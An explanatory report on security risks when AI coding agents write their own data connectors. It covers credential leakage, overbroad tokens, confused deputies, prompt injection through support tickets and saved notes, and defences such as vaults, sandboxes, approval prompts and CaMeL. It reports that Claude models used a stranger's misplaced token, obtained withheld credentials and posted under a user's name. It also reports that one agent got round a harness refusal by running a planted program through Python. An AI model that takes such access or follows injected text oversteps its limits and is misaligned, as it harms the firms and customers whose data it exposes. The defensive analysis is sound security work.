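This account and the one about the Confluence pages come from the vendor NordLayer. The mechanism is still plausible, because a command's output becomes part of the model's input, which is usually sent to another company's servers.

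The assistant could have used the token without reading it. The commands below show the difference.

```bash
# Puts every secret in the file into the model's input:
cat .env

# Uses one token and prints only GitLab's reply:
TOKEN=$(grep '^GITLAB_TOKEN=' .env | cut -d= -f2-)
curl --header "PRIVATE-TOKEN: $TOKEN" \
     "$GITLAB_URL/api/v4/projects/17/merge_requests"
```

The second version works only if the agent uses it every time. Keeping the GitLab token separate from the production passwords is safer, because a careless command then exposes less.

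An informal test by Kevin Roleke suggests that such exposure is common. He planted realistic secrets in six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around the code and help with the setup. Every agent exposed at least one secret in each project on each run. In one project with several secrets, the agents exposed only one on average, perhaps because the secrets were spread across several files.

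### How credentials collect around agents

Agents also make new copies of credentials. If a developer approves a command in Claude Code by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro, which sells application security, found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. The files exposed 2,539 secrets, including the owner password of a medical-records database. The secrets were in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of those with such a file.

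Claude Code tries to prevent this by setting Git, the program that tracks and shares code changes, to ignore the file. But that rule stays on the developer's machine, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project elsewhere. Common scanning tools also miss many of these secrets because they search for the distinctive formats of API keys, while a password in a command can look like an ordinary word.

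Developers also write keys into the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. Radware's *The New .env* examined repositories that leaked a credential through such a file. In two thirds of them, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, which suggests that developers wrote it down specifically for the agent.

Even if these files never become public, any agent that later works in the same folder can read them. GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* lists old test tokens with excessive permissions as a common hazard, and reports that the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

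### When the model uses a credential it found

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes two such cases that Anthropic recorded while its staff were testing the model before release.

In the first case, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't signed in. It searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that somebody had misplaced there, and used it instead of asking the user to sign in. The model knew the token belonged to a different person.

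In the second case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the chat service Slack on the computer where it was running. It used the token with a command-line program to send a question to a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name.

An agent-written connector can go wrong even when every technical permission is in place, as in the Slack case. Anthropic had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer, and the token worked, but the user had not asked the model to post messages in their name. The GitHub case is more serious because the token belonged to someone uninvolved in the task.

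Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of the actions Opus 4.6 took during staff's everyday use of Claude Code. This turned up "occasional" further incidents, including aggressive attempts to obtain authentication tokens, but Anthropic gives no rate. The cases are credible, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

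Later system cards report similar behaviour. According to a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview*, early versions of that model in some cases obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. Attempts to enter a service illegitimately were rarer still, according to the same card.

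A completion is one response from the model. At a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produced 100,000 completions a day would see ten such attempts daily. The true rate is lower, but a large company can't assume such an attempt will never happen.

### A token for reading invoices that can also change them

The credential that somebody provides for a task can also permit too much. The overdue-invoice script only reads data. Suppose the accounting service offers a scope called `invoices.read` and a wider one called `invoices`, which also permits changes. Last year, a developer created a token with the wider scope for a script that records payments, and the firm now uses the same token for the overdue list. Both of these requests succeed:

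```text
GET /invoices/8812                       returns the invoice
PUT /invoices/8812  {"status": "paid"}   marks it as paid
```

If the token had only the scope `invoices.read`, the server would refuse the second request.

An agent might send such a request while trying to be helpful. For example, it might cancel 30 of the overdue invoices because they look like duplicates. The server would accept the cancellations because the token permits them, and its ownership check wouldn't stop them because the invoices belong to the firm.

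In the ServiceNow study, terminal agents sometimes tried to change something when a task only asked for information. At the same rate, an agent that redid the firm's list from scratch every week for three years would make roughly 156 × 9 / 465 ≈ 3 such attempts. The firm's tasks and model would differ from those in the study, so the real number could be much higher or lower. A saved script that contains only GET requests avoids this particular risk.

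### The confused deputy

Programs with too much authority were a problem long before AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that let customers run programs on its computers. One program it offered was a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

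Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted with authority from two sources. It had the customer's authority to write to the customer's files and Tymshare's authority to write to the compiler's directory, but it could not specify which it was using for a particular file.

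The obvious fixes didn't work well. If the compiler rejected the name of the billing file, Tymshare would have to update the compiler whenever it added another sensitive file. If the compiler rejected every file in the directory, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

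An agent that many people share can become a confused deputy. Suppose the firm adds its assistant to a chat channel for all staff and gives it the finance department's token. A warehouse employee who has no account in the accounting service asks the assistant what a particular customer owes. The assistant sends the request with the finance token, and the accounting service returns the amount. The service has checked the token correctly, but nothing in the request shows that the question came from the warehouse. OpenAI's data agent avoids this by using the credential of the employee who asks.

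Hardy's solution was *capabilities*, which both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. Instead of a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have a separate one for its statistics. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

Lecture slides from UT Austin, *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do something similar on an ordinary Unix system. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler can write to that file but can't get access to another one by guessing its name. A firm could use a similar launcher to start the overdue-invoice script in a sandbox whose only credentials are one token for reading invoices and one for reading tickets.

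### Narrow tokens that expire

The most direct remedy is a token that permits only what the task needs and expires soon after the task ends. The table compares some credentials the firm could use for the invoices.

| Credential | What a mistaken or stolen request could do |
|---|---|
| The employee's login session | Anything she can do in the accounting service, perhaps including payments |
| Token with the scope `invoices` | Read and change all 12,400 invoices |
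| Token with the scope `invoices.read` | Read all 12,400 invoices |
| The same token, valid for one hour | Read all 12,400 invoices until the hour is over |

A short lifetime limits the damage if somebody steals the token. If the script runs once a week with a new one-hour token each time, stolen copies could work for at most 52 hours a year. A permanent key works for all 8,760 hours unless somebody notices the theft and cancels it, which people often don't do. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many secrets in public code stayed valid long after developers published them.

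An *audience-bound* token also names the service it is meant for, so other services reject it. According to TinyFish, an AI company, the MCP specification for signing in has included both these tokens and narrow scopes since at least June 2025.

A firm can narrow a token only to the scopes the service offers, so if the service offers a single key with full access, the firm can't restrict it. A narrow token also does little good if the agent can find a wider one. Anthropic found in its monitoring that Opus 4.6 occasionally used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. So the firm also has to remove other credentials from the place where the agent runs, or use a sandbox that hides them.

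### A separate identity for the agent

A firm can give the assistant its own account in each service, as it would for a new employee. The accounting service could then let the assistant read invoices without letting it change them, even if the employee using it can do both. The service's logs would show which requests came from the assistant, and the firm could close the assistant's account without locking anyone else out. In the Confluence case, the server couldn't distinguish the assistant's requests from the employee's because the assistant was using the employee's token.

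However, a single account for all users would recreate the confused deputy, since the warehouse employee could again read whatever the assistant can read. The service, or a program in front of it, has to consider both the assistant and the person who asks, and allow only what both may do:

permitted actions = the assistant's permissions ∩ the user's permissions

Suppose the assistant may read invoices and tickets. A finance employee may read and change invoices but has no access to tickets, so through the assistant she can only read invoices. A warehouse employee may read tickets but not invoices, so through the assistant he can only read tickets. Neither gains access by using the assistant.

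Under this rule, the finance employee can't get the list of customers with tickets unless somebody also gives her access to the helpdesk. The firm may find this inconvenient, but somebody then has to decide whether she should see the tickets.

Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The firm would run the weekly list under the reading identity and use the writing identity only for jobs that are supposed to change data.

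### Credentials that the agent never sees

The third remedy is to keep credentials out of the agent's code. The script sends its request without a key to an intermediate program, often called a gateway. The gateway checks which service the request is for, takes the matching key from a protected store called a *vault*, adds it to the request, and sends the request on. It then returns the reply to the script without the key. Cloudflare's Code Mode and Zapier's kit for coding agents keep keys away from the agent in roughly this way.

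If the firm in the configuration-file incident had kept its credentials in a vault, the file would have contained no passwords for the assistant to read, which would have prevented most of the exposure.

A service can still reveal a key by repeating it in a reply, for instance in an error message. hoop.dev's *Credential leakage risks in AI coding agents* describes a gateway that hides such values before the reply reaches the agent. The gateway can also block commands that list secrets, or require a person to approve them. hoop.dev sells this gateway, and its post describes what the product is designed to do, which is weaker evidence than a test.

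A vault protects only the keys stored in it. If an agent finds a GitHub token left elsewhere, it can still add that token to a request. To prevent this, the firm would have to send all the agent's network traffic through the gateway and have the gateway remove any credentials a script supplies.

### A test of a vault

Kenney and colleagues tested such an arrangement, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, the company that makes it. The product gives the agent's code a list of connector names. When the code sends a request to a connector's registered address, software outside the code adds the key.

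The researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, a source of economic statistics. They made 16 security checks across the two experiments and wrote down the result they expected from each beforehand.

They first had to show that the vault was adding a key, because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. They sent GitHub a request for the signed-in user's details. The code supplied no credential, but GitHub returned an account's details, so the vault must have added the key.

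They then looked for the key in places where code might find it. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and the sandbox had none of 12 files in which programs commonly keep credentials. The researchers also sent requests to three *echo services*, which return a copy of whatever they receive, and found no key in the copies. OpenAI's API, which wasn't the registered address of either connector, replied that the request had no credential. The researchers got no answer from the internal addresses where programs running on Amazon's or Google's cloud can often obtain credentials.

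All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the request parameters. The researchers counted this failure separately because no key leaked. A company that moves its keys into a vault still has to configure each connector correctly.

The study is good evidence that the basic design works under normal conditions, but weak evidence about determined attackers. The researchers chose the checks themselves and didn't repeat them to see whether the results varied. They didn't test *redirects*, in which a service's reply directs the caller to a different address. If the vault sent the key there too, a hostile site could collect it. They also didn't test what happens if an attacker takes over an approved service, or whether a key can leak while the vault renews an OAuth token. They didn't verify how the vault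 encrypts keys, how well it separates customers, or whether its logs are complete.

The researchers disclose these gaps and describe the study as a functional evaluation, not a certification. Their openness makes the results more believable, but an independent team would still need to test the omitted cases.

### Misusing access without seeing the key

An agent can misuse the access a key gives without ever seeing the key. Suppose the vault holds the accounting token with the wider scope. The agent's script sends a request to mark invoice 8812 as paid, the gateway adds the token, and the accounting service changes the invoice. The firm then stops seeking payment from a customer who hasn't paid, even though the token was never exposed.

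Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own assessment of the vault. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score falls from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a chat, from 25 to 12 for hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with excessive permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but their doubts about the vault deserve some credence because they have a stake in the product.

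They recommend that software outside the model check every action against fixed rules, and that a person approve actions such as deletions, bulk exports and changes to production data. The firm's gateway could use these rules for the overdue list:

```text
GET  accounting  /invoices     allow up to 150 requests per run
GET  helpdesk    /tickets      allow up to 80 requests per run
PUT  accounting  /invoices/*   ask a person
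anything else                  refuse
```

The script stays within both limits, so it can run normally. If the agent tries to mark an invoice as paid, somebody has to approve the change first. The rules work even if the token grants more access than the agent needs, which helps when a service offers no narrow scopes.

However, somebody has to maintain the rules. Once the firm has more than 15,000 invoices, the script will need more than 150 requests and the gateway will stop it partway through. Such rules are also harder to write for services that use the same type of request for searches and changes, because the gateway has to examine the contents of each request.

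These rules also can't control what the agent does with data it is allowed to read. The permitted requests give it every customer's invoices, including the thousands that aren't overdue. If the agent can also send data to other addresses without going through the gateway, it can pass those invoices on even though it never saw the key.

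## How can outside text turn a data script into a leak, and what prevents it?

An agent might send the firm's invoices to an outsider because of text it read in a support ticket. A *prompt injection* is text that an agent reads while working and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Whoever writes the text needs no password for the accounting service, because the agent already has access.

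### Why do agents follow text from strangers?

A language model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the contents of any file or web page as one sequence of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models can't reliably determine a passage's authority from its source. He named this problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

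Developers can train or instruct a model to be suspicious of such text, and companies sell filters that try to detect it. Willison objects that a filter that catches 95% of attacks is still a failure in security, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose somebody submits 50 hostile tickets, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the filter. The probability that at least one gets through is

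1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Supabase, which provides databases to developers, added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow commands in the data. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it.

### The three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has three things: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Almost any web request can send data out, including one that loads an image, because the request can carry data to whoever runs the server. A link can also work if the user clicks it.

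If any one of the three is missing, this kind of leak can't happen, although an injection could still make an agent delete something. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers found such leaks, and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. Nobody makes such fixes for a user who combines tools from different suppliers. The same is true for an agent that writes its own connectors, because it can create a combination that no vendor has examined.

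### How the overdue-invoice task meets all three

The danger can come entirely from what the task already requires. The firm's agent needs the invoices, which are private, and the tickets, which contain whatever customers typed. It also needs a network connection to download both, and that connection may reach the rest of the internet.

The finished script happens to offer some protection. It prints only the email address, number and date of each matching ticket, so the model doesn't read the customers' messages. Anthropic lists this as a privacy benefit of having agents write code. But the agent probably printed a few complete tickets while working out the helpdesk's format. And if the employee asks what the 41 customers were complaining about, the model has to read all of their messages.

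Suppose one message contains a fake notice from the firm's IT department asking for a copy of the customer list to be sent to an outside address. If the agent believes the notice, it can add a few lines to the script to send the list there, and the employee still gets the right answer to her question.

Data can also leave through a service the agent is supposed to use. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list recent support tickets, and the agent reads them with a credential that bypasses the database's row-by-row permissions. The agent follows instructions in one ticket and, without contacting any unfamiliar address, copies secrets from a private table into a new message on that ticket, where the attacker can read them.

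Supabase says no customer has reported such a leak. It offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the message. A helpdesk token that can read tickets but not answer them would have the same effect for the firm.

### Packages the script installs

The invoice script begins by importing `requests`, a *package*, which is code that other people published for reuse. A package runs with the same permissions as the script, so a malicious one could read the invoices and send them away without any text persuading the model. Keeping keys out of the agent's code, as a vault does, would protect the keys but not the invoices.

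Agents choose packages on their own, sometimes from memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a package and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Outdated versions may contain flaws that attackers know about and the developers have since fixed.

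The rates depended heavily on how the agents added packages. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, they wrote version numbers from memory, and every run was out of date. For Python, they mostly used a command that looks up the latest release, and no run was out of date.

A model can also invent a package name that sounds right, such as `numpyfast`. An attacker who guesses the name can publish malicious code under it. The program YUL checks each package an agent declares against the official registry before the declaration reaches the disk. If the package doesn't exist or is out of date, YUL blocks the declaration and returns the reason to the agent. With this check, the agents ended on the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs in which they had first chosen an old one.

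The check confirms only that a package exists, so it would accept an invented name that an attacker had already registered. It also steers agents towards the newest release, whereas some teams wait a few days in case somebody has tampered with it. For a script as simple as the invoice one, the firm could instead provide a short list of packages it has already reviewed.

### Saved scripts and notes

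An agent that saves its work can carry a fault from one session into the next. *EVOMAL* (2026) examines coding agents that keep a library of scripts they wrote themselves and search it at the start of each task. It focuses on the step where the agent writes and stores a script, because nothing guards that step. A blocklist can stop a script with a known bad name, but not harmful code that the agent has just written under a new name.

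A data file can also contain the hostile request. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), an agent summarises customer support records and saves the summary. The attacker controls the instructions for this task, so the agent saves a hostile request along with the summary. In a later session, the agent reads the file to submit it to a support portal and carries out the request. The two sessions share no conversation history, and the attacker never edits the file.

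The notes an agent reads at startup are especially exposed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent can't distinguish an entry its user wrote from one a malicious add-on inserted. Deleting the add-on doesn't remove the inserted entry.

If an attacker used a ticket to get the firm's agent to write in its notes that every overdue list also goes to a certain address, the agent would treat this as an established procedure in next Monday's session. The firm can reduce the risk by having a person review changes to saved files and running the weekly script in a mode where the agent can't alter them, as Shulman did with his GitHub tools.

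### Do the built-in protections work?

Most coding agents have settings meant to limit such damage. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of these settings in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison.

The researchers prepared 23 programming tasks and planted hostile material where the agent would come across it, such as in documentation, tool descriptions and web services. The agent could complete every task without following this material. The material mostly presented a harmful action as a routine step, for instance by saying that a release required uploading a secret. The researchers ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 trials in all. Separate programs checked files, databases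 and what the attacker's server had received to determine whether the agent had completed the task and whether the attack had succeeded.

The table gives the share of these checks that succeeded with each protection off and on.

| Protection | Attack checks, off → on | Task checks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No network access, or only to listed addresses | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| A reviewer for permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
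| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on which folders the agent can use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected text (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

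Each protection was tested on its own tasks, so the rows don't rank the protections. The 1.3% for forbidden commands, for example, means that the list covered the commands those attacks used. The list also improved the agents' work, partly because it stopped them from copying a signing key into reports that weren't supposed to contain one.

In one trial, Qwen Code's harness refused to run a program that the attacker had planted, but the agent then started it through Python, which was on the list of permitted commands. An agent that writes its own connectors needs an interpreter such as Python, so a list of commands can do little to control it.

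The filter barely helped, though only one harness allowed a comparison. The filter looks for wording typical of injections, but these attacks read like ordinary work instructions.

Many protections are also off by default. The researchers checked 40 harnesses for logging and the protections in the table. Permission requests are usually on by default. The researchers found a mode that skips them in 30 harnesses, and 26 of those leave the mode off until the user enables it. For the other protections, including logging, they confirmed 175 cases where a harness had one, and the user had to enable it in 83 of those cases.

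The benchmark used one model, simulated services and attacks that the researchers designed, so its percentages don't predict how often a real agent would leak data. The comparison between the on and off conditions is more reliable because everything else stayed the same.

### Removing general network access

The most effective way to stop data from leaving is to give the agent's code no outside connection. Codex runs tasks this way by default, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). But a data script with no connection can't download invoices, so the sandbox must allow some controlled connections.

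Cloudflare's Code Mode provides one with *bindings*. A binding is an object that the supervising software places inside the sandbox, with functions for one particular service. In simplified Python, the difference looks like this:

```python
# With a network connection, the script chooses the address:
requests.get("https://helpdesk.example/tickets", headers=headers)

# With a binding, it can only call a function of the object:
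env.helpdesk.list_tickets(created_from="2026-10-01")
```

The first line fails in Code Mode because the sandbox blocks all general network requests. The second reaches the supervising software outside the sandbox, which passes the request to the helpdesk's MCP server. In Hardy's terms, the object is a capability for the helpdesk.

The overdue-invoice script works under this arrangement if somebody has connected both services and the agent replaces the script's web requests with calls to the bindings. A line that sends the customer list to a stranger's server fails, whether it comes from a hostile ticket or a malicious package. Data could still leave in a ticket reply if the helpdesk binding includes a function for replying to customers, so the firm should offer only the function for reading tickets. Data could also leak through the chat window, which is outside the sandbox and may load an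 image from an address in the agent's answer. The protection also fails if a fault in the sandbox lets code escape.

The main drawback is that the agent can reach only what somebody has connected. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, agents passed 162 fewer task checks with network isolation on, and 161 of those required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install packages from a registry, and a planted package sent data to the attacker during installation. Isolation in Claude Code cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but the agent could no longer install the packages it needed, and its task score fell from 96% to 76%.

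### Lists of permitted destinations

A looser arrangement keeps the sandbox's network connection but limits it to a list of addresses. With the accounting service and the helpdesk on the list, the overdue-invoice script runs unchanged. If the script tries to send data to an unlisted server, the connection fails.

A list of approved addresses can't stop data from leaving through an address on the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of email. If the sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injection can make the agent include private data in a plausible message. Large shared services pose a similar problem because an attacker may have an account on the same file-storage site as the firm. The firm can prevent some of these leaks by also restricting the type of request, as with the gateway rules that let the script read from both services but not write to them.

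Varda and Pai prefer bindings to this sort of filtering because a filter's boundaries are often unclear. The supervising software may be unable to tell which traffic an API needs, and the model may be unable to predict which requests the filter will block. Varda and Pai are promoting their own company's design, but their objection is reasonable for a service that spreads its data over several addresses. It matters less for the invoice script, which uses two addresses and one type of request.

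A list is also easier to extend than a set of bindings. If the agent needs a third service, somebody adds a line, and the agent can write the rest of the connector itself. This can gradually weaken the list, since every entry is another place data could go.

### Approval prompts

In principle, asking the user to approve each command stops any leak the user recognises, and the agent can still reach any source the user approves.

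The employee who wants the overdue list would see one prompt to run the script, even though it sends 187 requests. If hostile text had led the agent to add a few lines that send the results elsewhere, she would have to find them in the code. Many finance employees couldn't do that, and a programmer might not check. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns that users get tired of it and that part of a request may be off the screen.

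Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness. A test that Anthropic ran gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 chances, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

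A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them and didn't get worse over time. Anthropic has therefore made auto mode, in which such a model reviews commands, the default on most plans. The gap is large enough to suggest that people who see one prompt after another catch very little, even though Anthropic designed the test and benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. Willison's objection to filters also applies to the reviewing model, because 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

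HarnessSecurity-Bench also used a model as the reviewer. With the reviewer in place, none of the attacks succeeded in the Qwen Code harness, but 82% did in Codex CLI. The reviewer also caused Qwen Code to lose half its task checks, while Codex CLI lost almost none.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands. So it may work better to ask the employee once, before the agent starts, whether it may read invoices and tickets without sending anything anywhere. Other software then has to enforce the answer.

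### Tracking where data may go

*Data-flow tracking* attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label attached as a program processes the data, and blocks any step that would send the data somewhere the label doesn't allow. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this to agents.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts facts from the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Because the first model never reads the tickets, nothing in them can add a step to the plan. In Willison's version, however, hostile text can still change the facts that the second model extracts. CaMeL's designers found this flaw, and Willison (2025) acknowledges it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

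Suppose the employee asks the agent to send each overdue invoice to the contact address in the customer's ticket. The plan might look like this:

```python
for ticket in helpdesk.list_tickets("2026-10"):
    contact = reading_model("Find the contact address", ticket.text)
    invoice = accounting.find_overdue(ticket.email)
    send_email(to=contact, attachment=invoice)
```

Anyone who can submit a ticket in a customer's name can set `contact` and so receive that customer's invoice, even though the agent follows the plan exactly.

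CaMeL therefore runs the plan in a special interpreter that labels every value with its *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). Each time the plan calls a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of rules (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The firm might restrict an invoice's readers to the finance team and the customer's registered billing address. If `contact` is any other address, the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the employee first.

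The agent needs no email to produce the overdue list. It can produce the list in CaMeL, and the rules would prevent the list from going to an outsider. The script would need changes, though, because CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python, without open-ended `while` loops like the one that fetches page after page. Somebody would have to build the paging into the tools that the plan calls.

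The drawback is greater for an agent that writes its own connectors. Such an agent learns an unfamiliar API from the documentation and the replies to trial requests, all of which come from outside. A planning model that sees only the user's request can't learn this way, so somebody has to prepare the tools beforehand. Users or administrators also have to write the rules and keep them up to date.

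Nikolaou and colleagues' own system checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a map of every order in which the steps could happen and tests rules such as

`AG(call_send_email -> recipient_trusted)`,

where `AG` means "at every point on every possible path". The invoice-sending plan breaks this rule because its recipient comes from the model that reads tickets. The system would reject the plan before downloading a single ticket and could ask the planning model for a better one. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

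*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with only a small drop in completed tasks. AgentDojo doesn't test coding agents. *A2M* (2026) tested a different data-flow defence, based on a system called Fides, with the model GLM-4.6. Three kinds of attack still succeeded 11 to 23% of the time, so tracking data doesn't guarantee safety if the rules or labels leave gaps.

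Strict labels cause the opposite problem because any value that depends on untrusted data also becomes untrusted, and after a few steps this can apply to nearly everything the agent handles. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such systems often ask a person to decide when an action breaks a rule, which brings back the problem of users tiring of these requests.

### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

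*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes setting a coding agent's permissions before it sees any untrusted text. A model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software then locks these permissions for the session. The main agent divides the work among sub-agents, and each gets only the permissions for its own part. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests and reads their output can't edit the source code, even if hostile text in the output tells it to.

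The researchers tested the system, CapScope, on five small repair tasks, with 75 runs under each of three permission setups. An injected action took effect in 47 runs with no restrictions, 33 with one set of permissions for the whole task, and 3 with CapScope. The agents completed 72, 68 and 68 repairs respectively. The average run took 316 seconds with CapScope, compared with 145 without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had blocked.

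CapScope alone wouldn't stop the invoice leak. It controls which commands an agent may start but not what a permitted script then does, and the researchers say it isn't designed to keep data confidential. The firm could still borrow its idea of dividing permissions. One sub-agent could read the 41 complaints without access to invoices, while another handled the invoices without reading any customer messages.

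### Safety and reach

All the defences that reliably stop data from leaving also limit the agent's ability to add sources. Suppose the employee now wants to know which of the 41 customers had a late delivery, and the courier has a documented API. With an open network connection and a credential, the agent can write the third connector in minutes. With a destination list, somebody must first add the courier's address. With bindings, somebody must connect a courier service to the sandbox, and CaMeL also requires somebody to write rules for the delivery data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes in general as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

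The firm can recover some of the lost reach by having the agent write scripts in one sandbox and running them in another. The agent could write the courier connector in a sandbox with open network access but only invented customer records, so hostile text could not make it leak private data. Supabase similarly advises developers to connect agents to test databases rather than live ones. Someone would then check the finished script and run it on the real data in a second sandbox that can reach only the three services.

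This works for a weekly list, because the script stays the same and no model has to read the tickets while it runs. It works less well for a one-off question that the employee wants answered in five minutes. The firm then has to either accept a short delay while somebody approves the new source or let the agent contact the courier, and anyone else, without approval.

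## How can an organisation keep track of access that agents create?

Suppose the firm lets the agent contact the courier. Maria, the employee, gets her answer within minutes, and the script stays in a folder on her laptop. She may run it again next month or pass it to a colleague. Nobody else at the firm knows that a program now links the accounting service, the helpdesk and the courier, so nobody else can check it, repair it or turn it off.

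### What a registered connector leaves behind

When a company approves a connector, it usually creates some useful records. The table compares them with what exists for Maria's script.

| | Registered connector | Maria's script |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The team that requested or built it | Maria, but no record names her |
| Purpose | In the request for approval | In her conversation with the agent |
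| Data covered | In the connector's settings | In the code |
| Log | One log on the platform that runs the connector | A separate log at each service, under Maria's name |
| Off switch | An administrator disables the connector | Somebody cancels every credential the script uses |

The middle column describes a well-run company. Some of the information in the last column can be recovered, since anyone who opens the script can see which addresses it contacts, and the harness may have saved a transcript of Maria's session. But the firm can't look for the addresses or the transcript unless it knows the script exists.

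Turning the script off can itself cause damage. If the script uses the accounting token that another program needs to record payments, cancelling the token stops both programs. If it uses Maria's login session, the firm has to lock her out of the service to stop the script.

### Whose name is in the log?

A service records the account behind each credential. If the script uses a token that Maria created, part of the accounting service's log might look like this:

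```text
09:02:11  maria.lopez  GET  /invoices?page=1   python-requests/2.32
09:02:12  maria.lopez  GET  /invoices?page=2   python-requests/2.32
09:04:40  maria.lopez  PUT  /invoices/8812     python-requests/2.32
```

The last column is the name that the calling program gives itself. It suggests that the requests came from a Python script rather than Maria's browser. It doesn't show whether she or an agent wrote the script, or whether she wanted invoice 8812 changed. The name is also easy to fake. An agent that operates her browser would leave the same entries as Maria.

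NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that an agent running under an employee's local account can impersonate her. This undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. The firm might blame Maria for a change she never requested, or she might make a fraudulent change and blame the agent.

### The Pentagon contractor allegations

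On 29 October 2026, Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to an internal US Defense Department system, where the agent ran for two months. A spokesperson for Accenture, a consulting company, said the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report for The Next Web, which did not verify it independently.

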